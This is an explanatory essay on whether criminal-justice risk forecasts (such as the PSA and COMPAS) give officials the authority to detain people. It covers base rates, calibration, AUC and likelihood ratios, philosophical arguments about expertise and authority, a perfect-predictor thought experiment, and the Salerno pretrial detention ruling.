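# Whether predicting what a person will do gives anyone the right to decide for them: risk forecasts in policing, bail and sentencing

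## What a risk forecast is, and what authority over a decision is

Risk forecasting in criminal justice uses recorded facts about people, such as their age and past convictions, to estimate how likely they are to commit an offence, miss a court date or attack a partner. Police forces use these estimates to choose whom to watch. Courts use them in deciding whom to release before trial, how to sentence and when to grant parole. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that American courts score more than a million defendants a year before trial. Most of the tools use fairly old-fashioned statistics, assigning a few points to each fact on a short list. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, found only one tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

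A risk forecast is a probability and doesn't include an instruction about what to do. People are jailed or released partly because of such forecasts, and people disagree about what gives anyone the right to act on them. The forecast's accuracy might be enough, or the right might have to come from something else, such as a law, a hearing or proof of something the person has already done.

### From a record to a decision

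Police have arrested Cole, an invented defendant aged 24, for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one past conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and last year he missed a court hearing. His county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common American tool for the period between arrest and trial.

The PSA uses nine facts about Cole and leaves out most of what anyone might want to know about him, such as whether he has a job or a sick mother. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that supports courts in using the tool, lists the nine facts in *How the PSA Works*: his age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six items about past convictions, missed hearings and incarceration. According to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), the designers built the tool from about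 750,000 past cases and gave each fact points based on how strongly it was associated with each outcome. Software adds up the points, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids court staff to do this by hand.

The totals turn into two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Suppose Cole gets a 4 on both scales and no flag. The *Sample Release Matrix* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department, in California, gives percentages for these scores. A 4 on the first scale means a 73% chance of appearing in court, and a 4 on the second means a 68% chance of staying free of arrest. This forecast describes a group. Of a hundred people with Cole's arrest score, about 68 should get through to trial without a new arrest, but nobody can tell from the score which 68.

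The same matrix turns the forecast into a recommendation. It is a grid, with one score along each side and a release level in each box. Cole's box is Level 1, the lightest. If he had scored a 5 for new arrest, it would have been Level 2. Under APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local team decides where to put that line, which the data do not determine. The team usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, jail staff and victim services, and it settles everything "from the colors used to shade each box" to the level inside it. Another county could order monthly check-ins for Cole's one-in-three chance of a new arrest. Severson and colleagues note that identical scores can therefore bring different conditions in different places.

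A judge then hears both lawyers and decides. The judge may consider things the nine facts leave out and may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. The grid does not include jail because, according to APPR, federal and state law determine who is eligible for detention. California Courts (2024) make the same distinction for a different tool: the score helps measure a person's risk and the matrix helps manage it, while statute and court rules govern whether a judge may detain anyone.

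### Arrests are not crimes

The PSA's designers wanted to know who would commit crimes, but the records they had showed who was arrested, so the tool forecasts arrests. Nearly all such tools do something similar, because there are no records of offences that never came to light.

Some crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested for crimes they did not commit. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness*, cite survey estimates that Americans report to the police about 52% of aggravated assaults, 47% of robberies and 34% of rapes and sexual assaults. They also cite a Los Angeles study in which fewer than a third of rearrests before trial led to a new conviction, though some of those cases were still open when the study ended. In their own work they count filed charges as crimes, "with misgivings", because charges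 are the data they have.

The gap between offending and arrest does more harm because it is not the same for everybody. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) give the example of marijuana, which Black and white Americans are equally likely to use illegally, though police arrest Black Americans for possession at about twice the rate. A tool can therefore forecast rearrest correctly and still be wrong about offending. They make this criticism of COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use. They also explain that designers often settle for predicting "any new arrest" when the judge cares about violence, because violent rearrests are rare and give a tool few examples to learn from, while arrests of all kinds are plentiful. But someone who is very likely to be arrested for drug possession may be no danger to anyone.

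Heavy policing also affects the inputs, since past arrests and convictions add points to a risk score. Pollanen models two groups that offend at the same rate, 3%. A typical risk marker appears on the records of 15% of the people who will not offend in the first group and 35% in the second, where police are more active. With the numbers Pollanen chose for illustration, a high-risk flag is right 64% of the time in the first group and 11% in the second. Real gaps may be much smaller, but it seems hard for any tool that counts marks on a record to avoid a gap in the same direction. Forecasts of missed hearings rest on better data, because the court itself sees who turned up.

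### How good the forecasts are

In an invented group of 1,000 defendants, 100 would commit a violent offence if released. That share, 10%, is the base rate. A tool gives each defendant a score, and officials choose a threshold above which a person counts as high risk. The tool flags 200 people as high risk, of whom 40 would offend and 160 would not. The 160 are false positives. The 60 people who would offend but are not flagged are false negatives.

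So the flag is right one time in five. It still carries information, since 20% of the flagged group would offend against 7.5% of everyone else (60 out of 800). Officials who dislike the result can move the threshold, and then they get a different mixture of mistakes:

| Threshold | People flagged | Would offend | Would not offend | Offenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 15 | 35 | 85 |
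| Middle | 200 | 40 | 160 | 60 |
| Low | 400 | 60 | 340 | 40 |

None of the three rows is the correct one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and that seems plainly right, because the choice depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who then hurts a person. There is a formula for the threshold, but someone must first assign a weight to each mistake.

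The term "false-positive rate" can mislead because it is used for two different measures. It normally means the share of harmless people whom the tool flags, here 160 out of 900, or 18%. Moore and colleagues use it for the share of flagged people who turn out to be harmless, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Their rates of 71% to 90% for various detention rules in New Mexico therefore mean that most of the people those rules would have jailed faced no new charge of any kind.

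Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that come true, is a worse measure. The invented tool is right about 780 people out of 1,000, or 78%, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 900. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) puts the best rearrest models at just under 70% accuracy over one or two years, but that figure is hard to interpret without the base rate.

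Researchers mostly use two other measures. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. Among people with a forecast of 10%, about 10% should do what was forecast. A tool that gave all 1,000 defendants a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated if 100 of them did it, but it would be useless because it wouldn't distinguish between them. A tool that is well calibrated in one place can also be poorly calibrated in another. In Calaveras County's matrix, a score of 4 for missing court corresponds to a 73% chance of appearing, but among the New Mexico defendants whom Severson and colleagues followed, 63% of those with a 4 appeared.

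The other measure, AUC (area under the curve), shows how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend was given a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with a tie counting as half. Coin-tossing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. If the three thresholds in the table are the only distinctions the invented tool can make, its AUC is about 0.64. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a systematic review of six real pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which puts the invented tool at the bottom of that range. For tools that courts use at sentencing, the larger studies they cite found values from 0.57 to 0.75. The New Mexico study, with 10,872 felony cases, found 0.713 for appearing in court, 0.678 for new criminal activity and only 0.584 for the violence flag.

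AUC does not reveal how often a flag is right, because it takes no account of the base rate. Pollanen makes the connection with a standard piece of probability. Divide the share of offenders whom the tool flags by the share of non-offenders whom it flags, and the result is the likelihood ratio. Then

odds of offending, given a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

In the invented example, the tool flags 40% of offenders and 17.8% of the rest, a ratio of 2.25. The odds of violence before the flag are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 2.25 gives odds of 1 to 4, which is the 20% from before. If violence were rarer, with a base rate of 3%, the same tool would have the same AUC, but its flag would be right only about 6.5% of the time.

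A realistic rate of rearrest for a violent felony before trial is 3%. Pollanen puts the rate at 2% to 5% in most American jurisdictions, and the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6. At those rates, a violence flag from a tool with a ratio of 4 is right between 8% and 17% of the time. For the flag to be right even half the time at a 3% base rate, the ratio would have to be about 32. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who forecasts without the score.

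The New Mexico results are consistent with this. There, 12.7% of people with a violence flag had new violent activity, compared with 4.7% of people without one. But nearly seven times as many people had no flag, so they accounted for most of the violence, roughly 450 cases versus 180.

In defence of the tools, Desmarais et al. point to decades of research in which statistical predictions beat unaided human judgement, and maintain that pretrial tools can and do predict new violent crime even though it is rare. A tool can do this and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. People flagged in New Mexico are almost three times as likely to turn violent as everyone else, but the flag is wrong about seven in every eight of them. Which of those facts matters more depends on what officials mean to do with the flag. It might be a good reason to phone someone before a hearing, but that doesn't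 make it a good reason to jail them.

Holding all 200 flagged people would prevent violence by 40 and jail 160 who were not going to hurt anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long they are held, whether the violence is a shove or a killing, and whether something milder would have worked. Some people would add that it depends on whether the state may ever jail the harmless 160 for other people's safety, however much violence that prevents. The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* reports that, for one common tool, 2.5% of the people classed as high risk for violence would be expected to offend violently within a month, so 200 month-long detentions would avert five violent crimes. The median respondent in a survey judged the harm of those detentions to be 40 times the harm of five assaults. Others may weigh those harms differently, but they can't avoid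 that judgment by collecting more data on rearrest. The law offers little guidance on how high the risk must be. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the legal scholars Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson know of no statute or court that has set a numerical probability, tied to a period of time, above which detention is justified.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

A surgeon may know much better than her patient that an operation is wise, and she may tell him so bluntly. But she may not operate without his consent, even if she is right about the prognosis. Her expertise makes her more likely than others to be right about the question, but the patient has authority, which is the right to make the decision. If the surgeon sedates him and operates anyway, she shows that she had the power to do it, not that she had the right.

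In Cole's case, different people have the forecasting skill, the physical power and the authority. The tool's designers may well be better than anyone in the courtroom at estimating his chance of a new arrest. The jailer has the physical power to hold him. The judge has the authority to order detention where the law allows it, even when the tool would forecast better. The comparison with the surgeon is imperfect in one respect, because Cole never agreed to let the judge decide. The judge's authority over him must therefore rest on something other than his consent to this decision, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

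How much of that authority stays with the judge depends on the role officials give the forecast. It can be used only to inform the decision. Moore and colleagues describe this arrangement in Albuquerque, where a prosecutor who wants a defendant held must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above "more likely than not", that no release conditions would protect the public. The judge sees the PSA score, and either side can argue against it. The prosecutor might show that a low-scoring defendant has boasted of planning to kill a witness, or the defence might show that a high-scoring defendant has finished a rehabilitation programme.

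A forecast can also set a default, an outcome that follows unless an official finds reason to depart from it. A 2018 California law would have required courts to presume that defendants "assessed as high risk" were dangerous unless the defence proved otherwise, but voters repealed it by referendum in 2020 before it took effect. Moore and colleagues see much the same thing wherever courts treat a high PSA score as a recommendation to detain, and they name New Jersey and San Francisco. APPR's *Promoting Success* rules out that use, stating that the matrix should never include detention and that the final decision always rests with the judge.

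In practice, a score meant to inform judges can become a default. APPR itself urges counties to limit the situations in which judges depart from the grid, because "exceptions may overshadow the rule". The concern for consistency is reasonable, but a judge who has to explain every departure from the grid, and never has to explain following it, is working under a default even if the policy describes the score as advice.

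Finally, a forecast can determine what happens to a person without any official deciding the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that a human adjudicator still has the final say in court at present. But a law could have the same effect without a machine. Moore and colleagues observe that a law of the form "if this condition holds, then detain" might as well be a line of computer code. Suppose a legislature ordered jail for every defendant with a 6 on both scales, and allowed no hearing. Deputies would still lock people up and a judge might still sign the form, but the legislators who picked the number would have made the decision before the police arrested anyone.

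## If the forecast were never wrong: arguments about who may decide

Much of the case against acting on risk scores concerns their mistakes. The violence flag in New Mexico was wrong about seven people in every eight, which is a strong reason not to jail people for being flagged. But a supporter of forecasting can reply that the tools will improve. Imagining that the county has a predictor that is always right helps to show which objections would remain however much they improved.

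Suppose Cole's county has a forecasting tool that has made a million forecasts, all of which have come true. It forecasts offences rather than arrests, and it works equally well for every race and neighbourhood. On Thursday, as the judge is about to release Cole, the tool forecasts that unless someone interferes, Cole will stab a man named Reese to death outside a bar on Saturday night after an argument about a parking space. Cole has never met Reese and has no plan to hurt anyone.

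"Always right" here means right about what people will do if nobody interferes. If Cole were going to stab Reese whatever anyone did, jailing him wouldn't save Reese and the forecast would be useless.

### From knowing to deciding

A supporter of the predictor might argue like this:

1. Knowledge: officials who use the predictor know best what will happen.
2. Outcomes: officials who know best what will happen bring about better outcomes than anyone else would.
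3. Authority: whoever brings about better outcomes may decide.

It follows that officials who use the predictor may decide what happens to Cole. Critics of real tools can attack the knowledge premise by citing the tools' substantial error rates, but in the thought experiment, that premise is assumed to be true.

The outcomes premise is less secure than it looks. Officials could respond to the forecast by jailing Cole, warning Reese or closing the bar early. To choose, they would have to judge how much a few days of Cole's liberty are worth, and perfect forecasts of stabbings wouldn't help them do that. Officials with poor judgment might use the same predictor to jail every future shoplifter, and do more harm than officials with no forecasts. Still, sensible officials with the predictor would surely save some people whom equally sensible officials without it would not. If even they may not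 decide, the authority premise is probably the faulty one, and most of the philosophical objections are objections to it.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone should be in charge because they know best. His reply is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this gives those people the right to rule.

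To support the denial, Estlund asks us to suppose that one religion is true and that its followers therefore know best what the law should be. Anyone who thinks that those who know best should rule must then accept the followers' rule, even while sincerely doubting that they know anything. Most people would refuse, and Estlund thinks they would be right to. He argues that a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to all of them, except those whose objections carry no moral weight, such as people who want to dominate other races. Claims to expertise usually fail this test, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

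The economist Bryan Caplan, who was defending a larger role for economic experts, disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He wrote that "because I know best", if true, seems a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already explained in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question wasn't rhetorical. He thought some people do have a good answer to it, but that knowing best isn't one.

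The perfect predictor somewhat weakens Estlund's argument, which relies on reasonable doubt about who the experts are. After a million correct forecasts, nobody could reasonably doubt the one about Saturday. But people could still reasonably disagree about what to do with Cole, and no track record would settle that, because nobody can check an answer about the value of liberty against later events. So Estlund's argument still applies, but only to the decision about how to respond to the forecast.

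Estlund thinks accuracy matters to authority. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, and neighbours may not punish a man the jury acquitted. The verdict binds them even if it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. A coin toss would not bind them in the same way. On this view a procedure must be reasonably accurate to have authority, but being more accurate than the procedure doesn't give a person that authority. A court might well improve its procedure by hearing the predictor's forecast as evidence, but a jailer who had the same forecast and no court order would still have to let Cole go.

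Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, reach a similar conclusion about automated decisions in general. They distinguish who may exercise power from how that person should exercise it and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency all concern how someone uses power. Magistrate Smith's accuracy therefore can't explain why he may set a defendant's bail conditions and Joe may not, since Joe might be more accurate. In another of their examples, a skilled investor would manage an impulsive friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take it over. That case is somewhat easier than Cole's, because the friend's bad decisions mostly hurt the friend, whereas Cole is going to kill someone else.

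Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of a right to decide. The first is consent, which has to be informed and voluntary, but a defendant who dislikes the risk tool can't take his case to a different court. The second is what the philosopher John Rawls called public reason, meaning justifications that no reasonable person would reject. That may work for basic rights, but reasonable people disagree about details such as how many false positives to accept for each false negative. A perfect predictor would make no errors, but a county would still have to choose which offences to act on and how far ahead. The third source, and the one they are most hopeful about, is democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the rules. They also point out that a company that builds a risk tool gains power over defendants that nobody has authorised. In Cole's county,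 whoever set the predictor to look for stabbings rather than tax fraud would have this kind of power.

A vote doesn't remove every objection either. A majority could vote to jail everyone the predictor expects to steal a bicycle. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) argues that a policy can be too harmful to be legitimate even if citizens have approved it.

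### Raz's route from expertise to authority

Joseph Raz made the best-known attempt to connect expertise with authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that authorities exist to serve the people they direct, by helping them do what they already have reason to do. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by working things out alone (quoted in Rubel and colleagues).

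They illustrate it with the guide on a wildlife tour. The tourists want to take photographs and stay alive. When the guide tells them to leave, they do better to go at once than to form their own views about the animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that, for Raz, such a directive replaces some of the tourists' own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz also added a limit, which *The Service Conception* calls the independence condition. Acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. Choosing a husband or wife would be an obvious exception, even if a matchmaker would choose better.

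This view challenges Estlund's because it makes knowing better a large part of what gives someone authority, and it seems to apply to a predictor that is never wrong.

The judge has good reason to keep Reese alive and to avoid jailing harmless people, and she can only do worse by preferring her own guess about what Cole will do. But the encyclopedia distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A forecast, like a doctor's diagnosis, has the theoretical kind. It gives the judge no directive until somebody attaches a recommendation to it, as the local team does when it fills in the PSA's grid. The members of that team are therefore the people who might have practical authority over her.

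Whether they meet Raz's test depends on all the judge's reasons, and preventing stabbings is only one of them. She also has to apply the law on who is eligible for detention, hear both sides and explain her decision. If she treated the grid as binding, she might save Reese but fail at much of the rest of her job. The independence condition gives her only limited protection, because defendants need correct decisions more than judges need the satisfaction of making them. But some people claim a right to a human decision no matter how good the machine is.

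*Against Deference to Authority* argues that if citizens obey the state out of automatic habit, but can break that habit for good reason, the outcomes are likely to be better than if they defer fully. Much the same seems true of a judge with an ordinary risk score. She might normally rely on it, but stop when she learns that a low-scoring defendant has threatened a witness. The perfect predictor's forecast would already reflect the threat, so she could defer to it completely on what Cole will do, though not on how to respond.

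For the defendant, the result depends on what officials do. Suppose the predictor shows that Cole will miss his hearing unless he takes an earlier bus, and the court tells him to take it. The instruction meets the test because he has every reason to attend and will do better by following it than by trusting his own planning. An order to stay away from the bar on Saturday might meet it too, since Cole has an overwhelming reason not to kill anyone and doesn't know that he is in danger of killing someone. Under Raz's thesis, Cole could then have a duty to stay at home.

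It is much harder to justify jailing Cole this way. Jail doesn't help him follow a directive, because it works whether or not he cooperates, and it stops him acting on most of his other reasons, such as the need to keep a job or look after a parent. Nobody needs to jail him if he would obey an order to stay at home. If he wouldn't, he may be failing in a duty, but a duty to obey doesn't automatically permit other people to use force. In Estlund's example, a man who has had a lot of help from a friend may be obliged to help clean the friend's garage, and to do it as the friend directs, but the friend isn't entitled to force him.

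Raz's account has other critics. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, doubts that good enough expertise exists for many complex political questions. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's directives lack authority if people find it no easier to identify what the expert requires than to work out the answer themselves. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, acknowledged that many readers found the account implausible, and defended it with some modifications. Today's risk tools seem to fail Raz's own test, even if these objections are mistaken. Cole's score of 4 for new arrest gives him no instruction to follow, so it can't help him act on his reasons.

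### What the person flagged can object to

Even if officials have the right to make decisions about Cole, he may object to the grounds they use. The score from a present-day tool reflects the behaviour of other people who resemble him in a few respects. Critics say that relying on it denies his right to be treated as an individual, but it isn't obvious what this right is. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, surveys several answers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that detaining someone on a prediction, however accurate, denies him equal respect. Antony Duff, another legal philosopher, argued that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen sees some merit in Duff's argument, but it can't explain what might be wrong with using risk scores at sentencing, when the person's own conduct has already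 defeated the presumption.

She proposes that the criminal law must distribute its burdens fairly and be justifiable to each person subject to it and to the public as a whole. This challenges the authority premise, since better outcomes overall don't show that officials may impose the burden on a particular person. She sets three conditions for using any fact as a predictor. People must have deliberate control over the fact. They must be able to know that officials use it, and roughly how. Any extra burden they can't avoid must bring larger benefits to the same people who bear it.

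Cole's nine facts meet these conditions to different degrees. APPR publishes the list, so he can find out what counts against him, and he could perhaps have attended the hearing he missed last year, but he can't change the fact that he is 24. Jorgensen would also exclude facts such as living in a high-crime neighbourhood, which people have little real chance of escaping. She is more comfortable with preparatory acts such as buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers also use. Police often want to keep their predictors secret so that offenders can't game them, but publicising this one helps because a would-be bomber who avoids the fertiliser makes the bombing harder to carry out.

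A perfect predictor would answer part of this objection. Jorgensen is partly concerned for innocent people who share a feature with offenders, and a predictor that is never wrong about individuals wouldn't flag them. But Cole still seems to lack some of the control he needs, though a supporter might say he can avoid the flag by not being about to stab anyone. On Thursday he has no plan that he could abandon, and if the forecast comes from thousands of correlations that nobody can follow, he can't discover what he should have done differently. Jorgensen also thinks the law should announce what it expects and then hold people to it. If officials jail Cole on Thursday, they take away his chance to do what the law expects on Saturday.

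Even if the forecast is never wrong, many people will feel that the person could still change his mind. The predictor's supporters will answer that he wasn't going to. Susser (2021), in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, treats the ability to thwart predictions as a hallmark of a moral person. He argues that police who intervene punitively before an offence either treat the person as an automaton, if they are sure what he will do, or sacrifice his interests to other people's, if they are unsure.

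This fails as an objection to the knowledge premise in Cole's case, because the predictor would have forecast any change of mind. Being sure about someone doesn't seem insulting in itself, either. A woman can be certain that her oldest friend won't steal her purse and still not think of the friend as a machine. Estlund, writing about voters, points out that it is easy to dance like a chicken in front of one's boss, though almost nobody will. Similarly, Cole is able not to stab Reese, though he will, so he would deserve blame on Saturday. On Thursday he has done nothing to Reese, and punishing him for the stabbing would be wrong even though the forecast is certain.

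### Who may count the benefits

The forecast about Reese was about one man, but police also forecast where crimes will happen, and even a perfect location forecast burdens innocent people. If three burglaries are certain to happen on one block tonight, police will send patrols, and residents who have never stolen anything will face a higher risk of being searched or arrested by mistake. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, Purves argues that concentrating patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods can be unfair for this reason, even if the forecasts are unbiased and the patrols reduce crime.

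The philosopher David Boonin answers arguments of this sort in a discussion of racial profiling. People who live with the most crime, he argues, also gain the most when it falls. Black Americans were about 52% of the homicide victims whose race the FBI listed in 2015, but 13% of the population. If the people who bear the burden also receive the benefit, it is hard to see how that is unfair.

Purves replies that officials are not always entitled to count the benefit. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Parry, in which an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with a man inside. A passer-by could shoot the attacker, but the man in the lift is a committed pacifist and refuses to be defended this way. The passer-by can't then justify the shooting by the life it would save, because the man has a say over what others do in his defence. Purves argues that police likewise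 can't justify patrols by their benefits to residents who have validly refused them. Residents might have good reasons to refuse, including a duty to protect their own children from the police. This objection applies to the outcomes premise, since officials can't tell which outcome is better until they know which benefits they may count.

The principle is persuasive, but how far it applies depends on how many people refuse. In a second version of the example, five people are in the lift, and one person's consent is enough to permit the shooting. Patrols need more support than that because they put innocent people at risk. Purves knows of no survey about predictive policing itself, but a Gallup poll he cites found that 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as before, while 19% wanted less. Reese would presumably accept being rescued.

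### When the killing is certain

Reese's case also provides the best argument for intervening. If officials know that he will die on Saturday and they leave Cole alone, all the harm from their restraint falls on Reese, who, like Cole, has done nothing wrong. It would be very hard to explain to his family that the county had known for two days and had chosen to respect Cole's autonomy.

The law doesn't generally make people wait for harm to occur before they act. It punishes attempts, and it lets police and bystanders use force against an attack that is about to happen. A man aiming a rifle at a window might still lower it, but few people would say the police must wait to find out. The county is certain that Cole will stab Reese, so it seems odd to forbid it to act when the police may act on a strong probability.

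One reply is that the gunman has already committed a wrong he must answer for by aiming the rifle. Aiming it is also good evidence of what he will do next. The predictor's forecast can replace that evidence, but Cole still hasn't committed any such wrong. That limits what officials may do to him and rules out anything meant as punishment, but it doesn't show that they must do nothing. Police may stop an innocent driver whose brakes are about to fail, even if stopping makes him late for work.

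Stone and Mittelstadt accept that the apartheid government of South Africa, which had no legitimate claim to rule, could permissibly enforce the law against murder because preventing murder was so important. Doing so didn't make the government any more legitimate. Similarly, anyone who knew what was going to happen on Saturday would be permitted to take the knife out of Cole's hand. That permission covers preventing one killing and ends when the danger does. It doesn't give the passer-by, or the county, a general right to make Cole's decisions. So the authority premise is false as it stands, but a narrower principle looks sound: someone may prevent a killing that would otherwise be certain to happen if doing so places only a small burden on the killer. Days or months in jail are not a small burden, and detention before trial faces other objections, which the US Supreme Court considered in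 *United States v. Salerno*.

### Warning, helping, watching and restraining

Purves proposes that police should choose the least harmful way of achieving any legitimate aim. To do that for Cole, officials would need a new forecast of what each possible response would achieve, because the original forecast held only if nobody interfered. If someone phones Cole, he may decide to stay home on Saturday. The stabbing then wouldn't happen, even though the original forecast was correct.

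The mildest response is a warning. Someone could tell Reese to avoid the bar, which would put almost no burden on Cole, or tell Cole what will happen if he goes. Nobody needs authority over another person to warn him, and if the forecast were certain, keeping quiet would be hard to excuse. How the warning is given still matters. Susser notes that when Chicago police visited people singled out by a forecast, the visit itself could embarrass them and mark them as dangerous.

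Officials could also offer Cole help, such as counselling for his temper. Susser anticipates the objection that police would be negligent to ignore a good predictor, and answers that social workers could use it instead. If the social workers are wrong about someone, the public has paid for help he didn't need. Cole may turn the offer down, so this too requires no authority over him. If accepting help became a condition of staying out of jail, it would need the same justification as any other restraint.

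Watching Cole imposes on him whether or not he agrees, and it affects the people around him. A forecast that is never wrong could probably justify posting an officer outside the bar on Saturday night, but not following Cole for a year. Posting the officer would also make it easier to justify restraining Cole later, because if he pulls out a knife, the officer can act under ordinary law on what Cole is doing rather than on the forecast.

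That leaves restraint in advance, and a better predictor makes jail harder to defend. If officials could reliably forecast the result of every response, they would know whether a phone call was enough, and if it was, they couldn't justify jailing Cole. They could make a case for holding him only if warning, help and an officer at the door were all certain to fail, and then only until the danger had passed, with a court to check the claim. Real tools don't compare responses this way. The PSA gives Cole one score for new arrest, which doesn't show what response would change his behaviour.

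Restraint also prevents anyone from testing the forecast. If the county jails Cole until Sunday, nobody will see whether he would have stabbed Reese. If it jailed everyone its predictor flagged, it would soon have no recent cases for checking whether those flags were still accurate, however good the predictor's record had been at the start.

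## Jailing people before trial because they are expected to offend: United States v. Salerno

American courts have long jailed some accused people to make sure they turn up for trial. Openly jailing them because a judge expects them to commit new crimes is more recent. *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) describes how judges used to do this quietly, by setting bail they knew a defendant couldn't pay. Congress explicitly allowed the practice in Washington, D.C., in 1970 and extended the power to all federal courts in the Bail Reform Act of 1984. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution permits it in at least some cases.

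### Two men from the Genovese family

Officers arrested Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro in March 1986 on a 29-count indictment. The charges included fraud, extortion, illegal gambling, and racketeering that involved conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors asked the trial court to hold both men, arguing that no conditions of release would keep the public safe. Using wiretapped conversations, they described Salerno as the boss of the Mafia's Genovese crime family and Cafaro as one of its captains. Two witnesses were ready to testify that Salerno had personally taken part in murder plots. Salerno produced character witnesses and a doctor's letter about a serious illness, while Cafaro dismissed the recordings as "tough talk".

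The court ordered both men held. It reasoned that a criminal business needs constant attention, so its leaders would go back to running it, and that running it involved threats, beatings and murder. This forecast, unlike Cole's risk score, rested on evidence of what the two men were already doing.

An appeals court reversed the order because the criminal law holds people to account for what they have done, not for what they may do later. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that this kind of detention isn't punishment, since Congress meant it to prevent crime and it wasn't excessive for that purpose. He concluded that public safety can sometimes outweigh a defendant's liberty. The government could already hold enemy aliens in wartime, some immigrants awaiting deportation, and mentally ill people who endanger others, without charging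 them with a crime. Rehnquist also saw "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct".

The ruling is narrower than is often assumed. The two men challenged the whole law rather than its use against them, so they had to show that no application of it could be valid. The majority found only that some applications could be valid, and it didn't say how likely a crime must be to justify detention. The closest it came to a standard was approving detention of a person who presents "an identified and articulable threat to an individual or the community". A Mafia boss whose associates are waiting for instructions fits that description, but it is much less clear that a defendant with a 6 on the PSA's arrest scale does, because the score gives the chance of an arrest for any crime and doesn't identify a threat to anyone in particular.

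### What the act requires besides a forecast

The act lets prosecutors seek detention for dangerousness only in cases involving a violent crime, an offence punishable by death or life imprisonment, a serious drug offence, or certain repeat offenders. Cole, who is accused of stealing a car, probably wouldn't qualify. Prosecutors must also show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the defendant committed the crime charged. These requirements stop officials from searching the whole population for risky people, and they ensure that detention starts with evidence, though not proof, that the defendant has committed a crime.

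The defendant then gets a hearing, where he may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. He may know something that changes the forecast, for example that the friend he supposedly plans to rob has moved abroad. The hearing has some value even when the forecast is right, because the person who would be jailed can argue about whether jailing him is worth it.

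At the hearing, the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably assure other people's safety. The judge must therefore consider milder measures before jail, and the government loses if its evidence is weak. But the standard limits detention less than it seems to, because it sets how sure the judge must be without setting how much risk justifies jail. If a prosecutor with good statistics proved beyond any doubt that a defendant had an 8% chance of being arrested for a violent crime, the judge would still have to decide whether 8% is too high.

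A judge who orders detention must give written findings and reasons, and the defendant can appeal at once. Written reasons let a higher court find mistakes and make a particular official answerable for the decision. The act also requires jails to keep these detainees apart from convicted prisoners where practicable, and a separate law limits how long they can wait for trial. The majority did not decide how long detention could last before it became punishment.

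Rehnquist defended the hearing procedures mainly as ways to make the forecast more accurate. But even a county with a perfect predictor would need the hearing, because someone has to weigh the threat against the defendant's liberty, and Congress gave that decision to judges.

### The dissents

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought the majority had made punishment acceptable by renaming it regulation. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime and that much of it happens at night, and then allowing courts to impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. By the majority's reasoning, the curfew would be lawful because Congress would be pursuing the legitimate aim of preventing crime, not trying to punish the unemployed. The majority could reply that such a curfew is excessive, but its opinion gives little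 guidance on what counts as excessive.

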